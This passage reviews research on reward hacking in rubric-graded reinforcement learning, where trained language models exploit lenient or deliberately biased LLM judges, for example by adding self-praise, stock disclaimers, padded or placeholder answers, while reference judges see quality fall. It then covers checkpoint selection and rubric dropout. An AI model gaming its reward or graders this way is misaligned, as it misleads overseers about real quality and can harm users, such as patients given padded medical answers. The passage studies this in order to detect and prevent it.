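The shared features can hide a serious failure even when every template is new. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained five small models on constraints from IFEval and IFTrain and tested them on new templates in IFBench. The average score rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, but GPT-5.6 Sol's average rating of how well the answers dealt with the user's actual request fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. On three other benchmarks that grade answers with rubrics, the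 trained models beat their starting versions in only 14 of 45 comparisons. The programs that grade IFBench, like those used in training, check only the constraints, so the template-disjoint test did not detect the decline in the rest of the answer.

A dataset cannot be split by author when a language model wrote all of it. For *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues at AI21 Labs (2026) built a training set and a benchmark with one automatic process. A single language model drafted the outlines and wrote the content requirements, and they used the same scoring method for training and testing. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on either their own data or IFTrain and measured the gain on five tests.

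| Test | Gain after IFTrain | Gain after LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | +5.2 | +1.1 |
| IFBench | +16.0 | +0.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | +2.8 | +39.9 |
| AdvancedIF | −1.8 | +0.9 |
| ComplexBench | −0.8 | +0.3 |

People outside both projects wrote AdvancedIF and ComplexBench. Goldstein and colleagues stress that their data improved the model slightly on these two tests while IFTrain made it worse, and they found that IFTrain taught the model to give very short answers. But gains of less than a point on a single model may be noise. The difference between a gain of 39.9 points on LIFT-Bench and one of less than 1 point on AdvancedIF is much too large to be noise. It could come from the shared task format, the shared scoring or a real skill at drafting structured documents that the other tests don't measure, and these five scores aren't enough to tell which.

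## What happens when the judge and the rubric that trained a model also grade its test?

When the test uses the same judge and kind of rubric as training, the score includes points that other judges wouldn't give, and it can rise while the answers get worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover. Neither problem is visible from the score alone. A developer can check for both by saving the model's answers to the held-out prompts and regrading them with different judges or without the rubrics.

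### One set of answers, two sets of judges

The most direct evidence comes from Scale AI, which sells training data. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model with one judge, then had that judge and three reference judges grade the same held-out answers. (Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving what the reward is supposed to measure.) All four judges used the same rubrics, grading instructions and reward formula, so any difference between their scores comes from the judges.

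Mahmoud and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on either 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts. They held out another 1,391 medical prompts and 2,201 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection that language models generated. Each subject had two training runs, one with GPT-4o-mini as a weak training judge and one with GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. The reference judges were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

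Mahmoud and colleagues compared several candidate training judges with the majority vote of the three reference judges, using the starting model's answers to 1,000 prompts in each subject. The table shows the two they chose.

| Training judge | Subject | Agrees with the majority | Wrongly says "met" | Wrongly says "not met" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | medical | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
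| GPT-OSS-120B | medical | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

Training can exploit the errors in the fourth column, because each one rewards the model for something its answer didn't do. In science, GPT-4o-mini gave undeserved credit on about a fifth of all criteria. Cheap judges are still common, partly because a model like GPT-OSS-120B costs much more to run.

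The reference judges aren't a perfect standard either. Compared with about 3,200 expert verdicts per subject, they scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" (maximum 100). GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, so by this measure the strong training judge is about as good as the panel. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5, only three to seven points lower than the panel. The experts had graded answers by older GPT-4 models against other rubrics, so this check doesn't show how well the panel grades answers from a model trained for hundreds of steps to score well with a judge.

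### The exploitation rate

Mahmoud and colleagues wanted to know how much of the credit a model gains during training is undeserved. Every 25 training steps, they had the model answer 300 held-out prompts and picked out the criteria that the training judge now marked as met but hadn't at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of these newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three reference judges reject:

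$$E = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three reference judges reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

Suppose the dog-bite prompt is in the held-out set, and the verdicts at steps 100 and 125 are as follows.

| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, step 100 | Training judge, step 125 | Reference judges saying "met", step 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wash the wound with soap and running water | 5 | met | met | 3 of 3 |
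| See a clinician the same day | 5 | not met | met | 3 of 3 |
| Find out whether the dog has had a rabies vaccination | 4 | not met | met | 0 of 3 |
| Raise the user's own tetanus vaccination | 4 | not met | met | 1 of 3 |
| Stay under 150 words | 2 | met | not met | 0 of 3 |

The new credits are the clinician, rabies and tetanus criteria, whose weights total 5 + 4 + 4 = 13. The rabies credit is the only one that all three reference judges reject, so the exploitation rate is 4/13, or 31%. Two of the three also reject the tetanus credit, so a majority rule would have given 8/13, or 62%. Requiring all three judges to agree makes the measure conservative, and Mahmoud and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds.

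Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. So even with a training judge that agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria, roughly a fifth of the new credit was credit no reference judge would have given.

The exploitation rate counts the credits a model gains between two checkpoints but ignores those it loses, so it does not measure how much of the overall gain is false. A criterion that the judge grades inconsistently can be counted repeatedly. Once real improvement slows, this inconsistency also accounts for a larger share of the new credits, which could raise the rate even if the model had stopped finding errors to exploit.

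In the weak-judge runs, scores from GPT-4o-mini, the training judge, rose sharply in both subjects. The reference judges' scores rose from 0.25 to 0.36 in medicine and from 0.30 to 0.35 in science, then levelled off. Training with the weak judge therefore improved the answers by the reference judges' standard, but by much less than GPT-4o-mini's scores suggested. In the strong-judge runs, the two sets of scores stayed close together.

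Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary with the random seed. They did repeat the weak-judge medical run with Qwen models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and both times the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The weak-judge and strong-judge medical runs also differed in their HealthBench scores and in a measure that Mahmoud and colleagues computed from the model's own probabilities, without a judge.

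### What the judges got wrong

Across the four runs, the training judges gave 53,447 credits that the panel unanimously rejected. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each one in a sentence, then sorted the explanations into three kinds of error. The examples here apply these errors to the dog-bite rubric.

| Kind of error | Share of cases | What the criterion requires | What an answer might get credit for |
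|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | wash with soap and running water | "Rinse the bite under the tap." |
| Treating something implied as if the answer had stated it | 34.6% | find out whether the dog has had a rabies vaccination | "A doctor will consider the risk of rabies." |
| Matching the topic instead of the specific claim | 29.4% | raise the user's own tetanus vaccination | "Keep your vaccinations up to date." |

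GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions were nearly the same for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign of general limits in checking rubrics rather than weaknesses specific to one model. The similarity could also partly reflect the method, since a single model diagnosed every case.

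Under the grading instructions, the judges were already supposed to mark a criterion as met only if the answer satisfied every part of it. Rubric writers could do more by splitting compound criteria, so that soap and running water become separate items. That would help with the first kind of error but not the other two.

### Judges with a known bias

A real judge has many biases at once, so it is hard to know which of them a model has learned to exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by planting biases themselves. In their environment, CHERRL, one judge scores the answer against its rubric, and a second judge checks for one chosen feature and adds a bonus if it finds it:

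$$r = r_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. If the feature is self-praise, an answer with a clean score of 0.60 that contains self-praise gets a reward of 1.10, which is more than an answer with a clean score of 0.90 and no self-praise gets. Qwen3-4B, the model being trained, receives information about the bonus only through the rewards.

Wang and colleagues planted four features, one at a time, in HealthBench and the instruction-following dataset VerInstruct. The features were particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a fixed format. In six of the eight combinations, the total reward kept rising while the clean score stalled or fell. The model didn't exploit blessing phrases on VerInstruct or the fixed format on HealthBench, possibly because answers with those features were too rare for it to discover the bonus.

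They then tested the trained models on IFBench after VerInstruct training and on HealthBench after HealthBench training.

| Training | IFBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| No planted bias | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Particular words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Fixed format | 27.3 | not exploited |
| Blessing phrases | not exploited | 43.2 |

When the model exploited a planted bias, it always scored lower than it did after unbiased training, and with the self-praise bias it fell well below its starting score. A holdout scored with the biased reward would have shown a gain in each of these runs.

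An external test with a language-model judge can also miss the damage. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, the model that had learned self-praise on VerInstruct scored 10.5, compared with 10.3 for the starting model and 8.5 for the model with unbiased training. Wang and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's judge favoured the habits the biased models had learned.

Within each dataset, the model exploited a feature sooner if it had tended to appear in good answers early in training. Blessing phrases on HealthBench took 68 steps, while self-praise took 460 there and 478 on VerInstruct. This pattern is based on three features per dataset, but if it holds for natural biases, models will first exploit the ones that are hardest to distinguish from improvement. Length is a likely example, since thorough answers are often long.

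CHERRL shows that a model can find a judge's bias through rewards alone, but it doesn't measure how much ordinary biases inflate scores. A bonus of 0.5 is large and perfectly consistent, whereas a real judge's biases may be weaker and less consistent. The clean score also comes from a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, which has biases of its own.

### When the rubric leaves out what matters

A better judge can't fix a rubric that rewards the wrong things. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues took the model trained on medical prompts with the strong judge and compared its answers with the starting model's on 500 prompts. The three reference judges made the comparison with the rubrics and again without them. With the rubrics, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without them, they preferred the starting model on 78.4%. (The counts in the paper, which leave out ties, work out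 at 86.3% and 82.2%.)

For the rubric-free comparison, the judges rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall.

| Quality | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Training with the weak judge lowered the overall rating more than training with the strong judge did. In medicine, the rating fell by 2.26 points after weak-judge training and by about 1 point after strong-judge training. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

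The rubric-free judges still had instructions to pay special attention to factual correctness, and to rate an answer that lists many items but gets several wrong below a shorter, accurate one. These instructions count against the kind of answer the model gave after training, when its answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Judges asked only to choose the better answer might have favoured the starting model less often.

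The ratings for factual correctness may be lower because the answers made more claims, not because a larger share of those claims were false. Mahmoud and colleagues counted the claims in the answers at eight points in training. When a model's answer to a given prompt met more of the criteria that reward content, it also contained more claims, including more false ones. The share of claims that were false had almost no relation to those criteria (a correlation of −0.01). The extra false claims could still harm a patient who acts on them.

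### Criteria that reward content and criteria that penalise faults

The content of the rubrics may explain this. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalise faults, such as false statements or invented details, carried 8.6%. The imbalance exists partly because a rubric writer can list the facts an answer should contain but can't list every way it might be wrong, misleading or padded.

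During training, the share of content criteria that the answers satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, and the share of fault criteria they satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise was for safety-disclaimer criteria, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A model can satisfy many of these criteria by adding a standard sentence to each answer.

The decline on the fault criteria barely affects the score because those criteria carry little weight. The content criteria added 0.902 × 14.9, or 13.4 points, and the fault criteria subtracted 0.086 × 2.0, or 0.2 points. Even if the trained model had failed every fault criterion, it would have lost only 0.086 × 51.6, or 4.4 points, and its score would still have risen by about 9 points.

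This analysis is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't retrain the model on rubrics with more weight on faults, so they can't say that the imbalance caused the decline in quality. Automatically generated rubrics may also be more lopsided than ones that experts write. In addition, a company that sells training data has a commercial interest in finding that such rubrics reward the wrong things.

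But HealthBench's rubrics, which physicians wrote, also put most of their weight on content, with 76.1% on content and 22.5% on faults. The trained model's HealthBench score rose from 21.2% to 30.8%. Yet when the three reference judges rated the same models' HealthBench answers without rubrics, completeness rose by 0.84 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.42 and the overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41. That overall decline was much smaller than the one on the training project's own prompts.

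An external benchmark can therefore have the same flaw even if its authors had nothing to do with the training data. In the sum $S + A + T + J$, a gain that survives new authors, new templates and a new judge is counted as skill. If the new authors also reward content much more than they penalise faults, part of that gain comes from longer answers rather than skill.

### One judge for training and testing

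It is still normal to use a single judge for both training and testing. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) describe a method, developed at the company Handshake AI, for generating rubrics automatically. To test it, they split 1,704 HealthBench prompts into 1,204 for training and 500 held out. They trained two copies of Qwen3.5-9B, one with Rubricon's rubrics and one with rubrics from a rival method. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was the judge at both stages, using the generated rubrics for the training rewards and physicians' rubrics to grade answers to the held-out prompts.

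The Rubricon model scored 73.9% on the holdout. Tkachenko and colleagues report that this was 20.5% higher than the starting model's score, which implies that the starting model scored about 61% and training added about 12.6 points. They also had two judges from other companies regrade the trained models' answers.

| Judge | Rival method | Rubricon | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (training judge) | 70.8% | 73.9% | 3.2 |
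| GPT-5 mini | 64.8% | 67.5% | 2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6% | 57.1% | 3.5 |

The regrade supports the main claim, that Rubricon's rubrics made better training data than the rival's. Both models trained with the same judge and could have learned the same errors, so comparing them largely cancels those errors out.

Regrading with Claude Sonnet 5 doesn't check the 12.6-point gain, because Tkachenko and colleagues didn't regrade the starting model. Claude Sonnet 5 scored the Rubricon model's answers 16.8 points lower than the training judge did, but it may just be a stricter judge. If it scored the starting model at 45%, the gain would be about 12 points, close to the reported figure. If it scored the starting model at 52%, the gain would be about 5 points, and more than half of the reported improvement would appear only under the training judge's grading. To make the comparison, Claude Sonnet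 5 would only need to grade one more set of answers, those from the starting model.

### Judges that are related to the model or to each other

Using a different judge for the test does not guarantee independence. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) showed in *Preference Leakage* that a judge can favour a model trained on text from that judge or a related model. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. The three large models then compared the fine-tuned models in pairs on Arena-Hard and a similar benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0.

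The preference leakage score measures how much more often a judge picks its own student than a rival judge picks that student. Suppose GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%. GPT-4o's figure is 10 points above the average of 50%, an excess of 20%. Li and colleagues calculate this excess for both judges and average the two. For students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6% with Mistral 7B as the smaller model and 27.9% with Qwen2.5 14B, but for students of GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero.

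The score depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers.

| Who wrote the training answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model fine-tuned on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A close relative of the judge (GPT-4o, with GPT-4 Turbo judging) | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative (GPT-4o, with GPT-3.5 Turbo judging) | 2.8% |

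The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained to identify which student wrote an answer was right 82.4% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove their style or format roughly halved the score for the GPT and Gemini pair. This suggests that the judges respond to surface habits the students learned from the training answers.

In rubric-graded training, the judge supplies rewards, not example answers. In the closest case Li and colleagues tested, the large models only chose between pairs of sampled answers, and the score was 5.2%. They didn't test reinforcement learning with rubrics, which may push a model further toward the judge's preferences over a long run. Developers also often fine-tune a model on a stronger model's answers before rubric-graded training, so a model related to the stronger one might be a poor choice of reference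 judge.

Yes-or-no criteria reduce this kind of bias but don't remove it. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models grade their own and one another's answers against rubrics. On HealthBench, they compared each judge's scores with the majority vote of five judges and corrected for how generous each judge was in general. GPT-5 overrated its own answers by more than 4 points and the small model Gemma 3 4B by nearly 11, while the two Llama models showed no clear self-preference. On IFEval, where programs can check the verdicts, a panel of five judges from different families was less biased than its members but still not neutral.

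Pombal and colleagues also found that self-preference was stronger on criteria that describe faults. This makes the imbalance in rubrics harder to correct, because adding fault criteria won't help much if the judge overlooks faults in answers like its own.

Both training judges used by Mahmoud and colleagues come from OpenAI, as does GPT-5.4, one of their three reference judges. This overlap probably didn't inflate the exploitation rates they report, and if it had any effect, it made them too low. A credit counts as exploitation only if all three reference judges reject it, so any error that GPT-5.4 shares with the training judge isn't counted.

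### What a regrade can isolate

A regrade should cover the starting model's answers as well as the trained model's, because the judge effect $J$ is how much the gain shrinks, not how much stricter the new judges are. Regrading both models' answers to 500 prompts with three judges takes 3,000 gradings if each judge checks a whole rubric at once.

| How the developer regrades the holdout | What the regrade can reveal | What it can't separate from real improvement |
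|---|---|---|
| Unrelated language-model judges, same rubrics | credit that only the training judge gives | errors that language-model judges share, omissions in the rubrics |
| Human experts, same rubrics | errors that language-model judges share | omissions in the rubrics |
| The same reference judges, with and without the rubrics | omissions in the rubrics | errors that these judges make either way |
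| Human experts without rubrics | both judge errors and omissions, mixed together | the experts' own tastes |

The rubric-free results are on a different scale, so a developer can't subtract them from the rubric scores. If judges working without the rubrics prefer the starting model, the rubrics reward something the judges otherwise don't, but the developer still can't tell how many points of the gain come from it. The wording of the judges' instructions also affects the rubric-free result, and a developer could check how much by running the comparison with and without a warning about long answers.

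No regrade can reveal how far the model has fitted the authors or the templates, because the prompts stay the same.

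## How do held-out and external scores change as training continues?

Early in training, the training judge's score and a reference judge's score tend to rise together. Later, the training judge's score can keep rising while the reference judge's levels off or falls. The point at which the developer stops training therefore affects how much a gain in the training judge's score overstates the real improvement.

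Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern by using one large reward model in place of human judgement and training smaller reward models to imitate it. The smaller models then supplied the reward. As training went on, the scores from the smaller models kept rising, but the score from the large model rose and then fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that later work found a similar rise and fall in methods that don't use a reward model.

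### Two judges, every 20 steps

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in rubric-graded training. Most of them work at Scale AI, which sells training data. They used GRPO to train Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical or science prompts from RubricHub, the collection that Mahmoud and colleagues also used.

In *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), several language models proposed criteria for each prompt, a further step merged them, and a last step added harder criteria based on the differences between two very good answers. The medical rubrics average about 30 criteria, some of which reward surface features. For example, a rubric about an elbow injury in small children requires each of two names for the condition to appear at least twice.

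Every 20 training steps, each model answered a set of benchmark prompts. GPT-4o-mini, the training judge, graded the answers, and so did Claude Sonnet 4.6, a reference judge that costs about 20 times as much. The medical models answered the 1,000 conversations in HealthBench-Hard, and the science models answered ResearchQA, a set of research questions with rubrics drawn from survey articles.

ResearchQA is only partly external, because some of RubricHub's science prompts come from it. Of the 703 prompts in the validation set, 335 also appear in the training data, so Yang and colleagues report scores on the other 368. Those prompts still come from the same source as some of the training prompts, although the rubrics share no criteria.

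| Qwen3-8B | Medicine (HealthBench-Hard) | Science (ResearchQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest reference score | 31.2%, near step 240 | 67.5%, near step 200 |
| Average reference score, steps 400 to 600 | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| Average training reward, steps 400 to 600 | 98.0% | 94.8% |

In medicine, the reference score fell by about three points after its peak, while the training judge's score for the same benchmark answers rose to 72%. The gap between the two judges' scores grew from 29 points to 44. In science, the reference score fell by 21.5 points, to about 46% at step 600. Both smaller models' scores also fell after their peaks in both subjects.

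The bottom row shows training rewards, which are the training judge's scores for answers to the training prompts, so memorised answers could have raised them. But a holdout graded by GPT-4o-mini would probably not have shown the decline either, since that judge's scores also kept rising on Mahmoud and colleagues' held-out prompts.

### Can a biased judge explain the divergence?

Suppose Claude Sonnet 4.6 is too strict and always scores answers 10 points below their true quality. Its whole curve would be 10 points too low, but it would still peak at the same step. A training judge that was always 30 points too generous would likewise produce a curve that is too high but has the right shape. If $q(t)$ is true quality at step $t$, and $b_{\text{train}}$ and $b_{\text{ref}}$ are the two judges' fixed biases, the distance between their scores is

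$$[q(t) + b_{\text{train}}] - [q(t) + b_{\text{ref}}] = b_{\text{train}} - b_{\text{ref}}$$

This distance doesn't depend on $t$. A fixed bias can't make one curve rise while the other falls, so at least one judge's errors must have changed as the model's answers changed. Yang and colleagues therefore draw conclusions only from the growth of the distance, not from its size.

Random errors in the reward can't explain the fall either, at least in the simple case Gao and colleagues analyse. If the reward is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, some answers get high rewards partly because their noise happened to be positive. Selecting for high reward therefore raises true quality more slowly than the reward, but still raises it. Gao and colleagues suggest that scores fall because training moves the model towards kinds of answers whose quality the reward no longer measures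 well. For example, longer answers may be better up to a point, and a reward model trained only on answers shorter than that may keep rewarding length beyond it.

The divergence alone doesn't show which judge's errors changed. The answers might have taken on a style that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores too low, which would make its curve fall even if quality had not. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and give two further pieces of evidence that the training judge was the main problem.

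The two judges' disagreements ran mostly in one direction. At step 600, GPT-4o-mini judged that answers met 87.7% of the HealthBench-Hard criteria that add points, compared with 48.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-4o-mini accepted and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected 41.5% of these criteria, while the reverse happened for 2.5%. This is fairly weak evidence that GPT-4o-mini was too lenient, because the same pattern would appear if Claude Sonnet 4.6, the reference judge, were far too strict.

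The answers themselves are better evidence. Late in training, they were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer hit the length limit. An answer that stops halfway through a list is worse for any reader. Still, Yang and colleagues used only one reference judge and had no human experts grade the late answers.

### Rubric dropout

Yang and colleagues suspected that a fixed rubric is easy to exploit because it rewards the same shortcut at every step. Their remedy, rubric dropout, removes a random part of each rubric before computing the reward. At each training step:

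1. The model writes its group of answers to a prompt, and the judge grades them on the full rubric as usual.
2. The program picks a random share of the criteria to ignore, but always keeps at least three.
3. It computes every answer's reward from the remaining criteria. All answers in the group lose the same criteria, so their rewards are still comparable.
4. GRPO updates the model with these rewards. The next step uses a new random choice.

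With $m_j$ equal to 1 if the program keeps criterion $j$ and 0 if it drops it, the reward becomes

$$\tilde r = \frac{\sum_j m_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j m_j w_j}$$

In the dog-bite example, the rubric has five criteria, so a dropout rate of 40% removes two. Answer A was short and left out rabies and tetanus, while the longer Answer B covered both.

| Criteria dropped | Weight left | Answer A | Answer B |
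|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 12/20 = 0.60 | 18/20 = 0.90 |
| Soap and water, rabies | 11 | 7/11 = 0.64 | 9/11 = 0.82 |
| Rabies, tetanus | 12 | 12/12 = 1.00 | 10/12 = 0.83 |

Answer B wins under most choices of which criteria to drop, but Answer A wins when the program drops both criteria that Answer A fails. If the program dropped different criteria for each answer, Answer A could earn 1.00 while Answer B earned 0.82, and the difference would partly reflect which criteria the program happened to drop.

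Dropout should slow gains most when they rest on a single criterion. Suppose each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, and one answer leads another by 6 points of rubric weight. If the lead comes from one criterion with a weight of 6, it is 6 at half of the steps and 0 at the rest. If it comes from three criteria with a weight of 2 each, it is 2 or 4 at three-quarters of the steps. The average lead is 3 in both cases, but it varies less in the second. For a dropout rate $f$, the variance of the lead is $f(1-f)\sum_j w_j^2$, summed over the criteria on which the two answers differ. The standard deviation is therefore 3 for the single criterion and 1.7 for the three. Yang and colleagues offer this argument as motivation and don't claim to have shown that it explains why dropout works.

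The table shows the average reference scores between steps 400 and 600.

| Model and subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| 8B, science | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| 4B, science | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

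The method needs no extra judge calls and had little effect on the 8B model's average training reward, which changed by less than half a point in medicine and rose slightly in science. But Yang and colleagues used only training prompts to measure this effect.

Most of the medical gains could be due to chance. Every figure in the table comes from a single training run, except the one for the 4B medical model at 50% dropout, which Yang and colleagues trained twice. The first run scored 26.2%, three points above the model without dropout, and the second scored 23.1%, slightly below that model. In a separate test of five dropout rates on the 8B medical model, there were gains of 1.0 points at 30%, 0.4 at 40% and 2.0 at 50%, but a loss of 0.5 at 60%. These uneven results also suggest noise of about a point. The 8B science gains, at six to seven points, are harder to attribute to chance.

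Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. In science, the 8B models with dropout still fell by 16 to 18 points from their peaks and ended near 53%. Their peaks were only about two points higher than the peak without dropout. Stopping the run without dropout near step 200 would have produced a model scoring 67.5%, about 14 points better than either dropout model at step 600. Dropout is most useful when a developer can't tell where the peak is.

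A variant called block dropout addresses rubrics that repeat a requirement. If two criteria cover the same requirement and the program drops each with 50% probability, both disappear only a quarter of the time. Block dropout groups similarly worded criteria and drops each group as a whole, so the requirement disappears half of the time. Models trained with it scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than those trained with ordinary dropout in all six combinations of model size and subject. However, the largest difference comes from the 4B medical model's second pair of runs, and in the first pair ordinary dropout did better by 1.1 points.

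### HealthBench scores under a weak and a strong judge

Every 50 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues also tested their weak-judge and strong-judge medical models on an external benchmark. They used the same 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Training step | Trained with the weak judge | Trained with the strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 100 | 25.5% | 26.6% |
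| 200 | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| 300 | 28.2% | 31.7% |
| 350 | 28.5% | 31.9% |
| 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |

With the weak judge, the gain in score peaked at 7.8 points at step 200, then fell to 6.3 points by step 450. This is a loss of 19% of the peak gain, although Mahmoud and colleagues report 25%. With the strong judge, the score kept rising until step 350 and then stayed roughly level.

A fall of 1.5 points is small for a test of this size. It is about two standard errors (0.8 points each) if the per-conversation differences between the two checkpoints have a standard deviation of 25 points. Measuring from the highest checkpoint also exaggerates the fall a little. But all five later checkpoints scored below the peak, and the three reference judges' scores on RubricHub prompts levelled off over the same period. GPT-4.1 comes from the same company as both training judges, so it may share some of their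 errors and understate the decline.

### The self-internalization gap

Grading every checkpoint with three leading models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a stopping signal that uses only the probabilities the model being trained assigns to its own answers. This signal, which they call the self-internalization gap, measures how much the model's usual answers differ from those it writes when given the rubric.

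The developer puts the rubric in the model's instructions and has it write 10 answers to each of 300 prompts. For each answer, the developer computes the average log-probability per token twice: once with the rubric in the instructions, and once with the prompt alone. The gap is the average difference over all the answers $o$:

$$\Delta = \text{mean}_o\left[\ell_{\text{prompt}}(o) - \ell_{\text{rubric}}(o)\right]$$

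If the typical token of such an answer has a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it, the gap is ln 0.40 − ln 0.50, or about −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.46, the gap shrinks to about −0.08. If the gap were zero, the model would write the same answers with or without the rubric.

This works as a signal only if the answers written with the rubric are good throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this with the reference judges in both weak-judge runs. In medicine, the answers written with the rubric scored between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training, while the model's ordinary answers never scored above 0.38. Even the untrained model scored far higher with the rubric in its instructions than the trained model without it.

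The gap correlated strongly with the reference judges' score in all four runs (0.91 to 0.97). Two curves that both rise for most of a run will correlate strongly anyway, so the timing of the peak is a better test. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the reference judges' score. The training judge's score on the same held-out prompts peaked at the last checkpoint or one evaluation before it, even where the reference score had peaked much earlier.

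Mahmoud and colleagues also calculated how many points of the reference score a developer would lose by choosing a checkpoint with each signal. For weak-judge medical runs with models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the loss was at most 0.13 points with the self-internalization gap and between 0.45 and 1.81 points with the training judge's score. The absolute losses are small because the reference score had mostly levelled off. In the science run of Yang and colleagues, the reference score fell by more than 20 points, so a developer who chose the wrong checkpoint would have lost far more.

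The gap can't show faults in the rubric, because its target is answers written to satisfy the rubric. The gap kept closing until the end of the strong-judge medical run, although judges who didn't see the rubrics preferred the starting model to the trained one.

### Choosing a checkpoint

A developer who keeps the checkpoint with the best score from the training judge will usually keep the last one. That was a reasonable choice in the strong-judge runs, where the reference score also peaked near the end, but a poor one in the weak-judge runs. Holding out prompts doesn't solve this, because the same judge grades them.

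Stopping at a fixed step doesn't solve it either. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with planted biases, the model began exploiting some biases hundreds of steps later than others. *SimHack* (2026), which covers 33 training set-ups, finds that when exploitation begins depends on the set-up, chance and how inclined the model was to exploit the reward at the start. For example, sampling more answers per prompt made exploitation start earlier. Many developers also add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping earlier, so it didn't raise the peak. Mahmoud and colleagues used a small penalty, and their weak-judge runs still went past the peak.

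The simplest alternative is to have a strong reference judge grade held-out answers at regular intervals. This costs less than the judge's price suggests, because it grades so few answers. One pass over the 29,418 science prompts, with 16 answers each, requires about 471,000 gradings from the training judge. Grading 300 held-out answers at each of 20 checkpoints requires only 6,000 from the reference judge. If each of those costs 20 times as much, together they cost the same as 120,000 training-judge gradings and add about a quarter to the grading bill.

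Developers should report a score from prompts that they did not use to choose the checkpoint. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) split its test items in half and picked the best checkpoint on one half. That checkpoint beat the last one by 1.33 points on that half, but by only 0.05 on the other. These models were trained on example answers rather than rewards, and their checkpoints seem to have differed little. A rubric-trained model whose reference score has fallen by 20 points would benefit much more from an earlier checkpoint.

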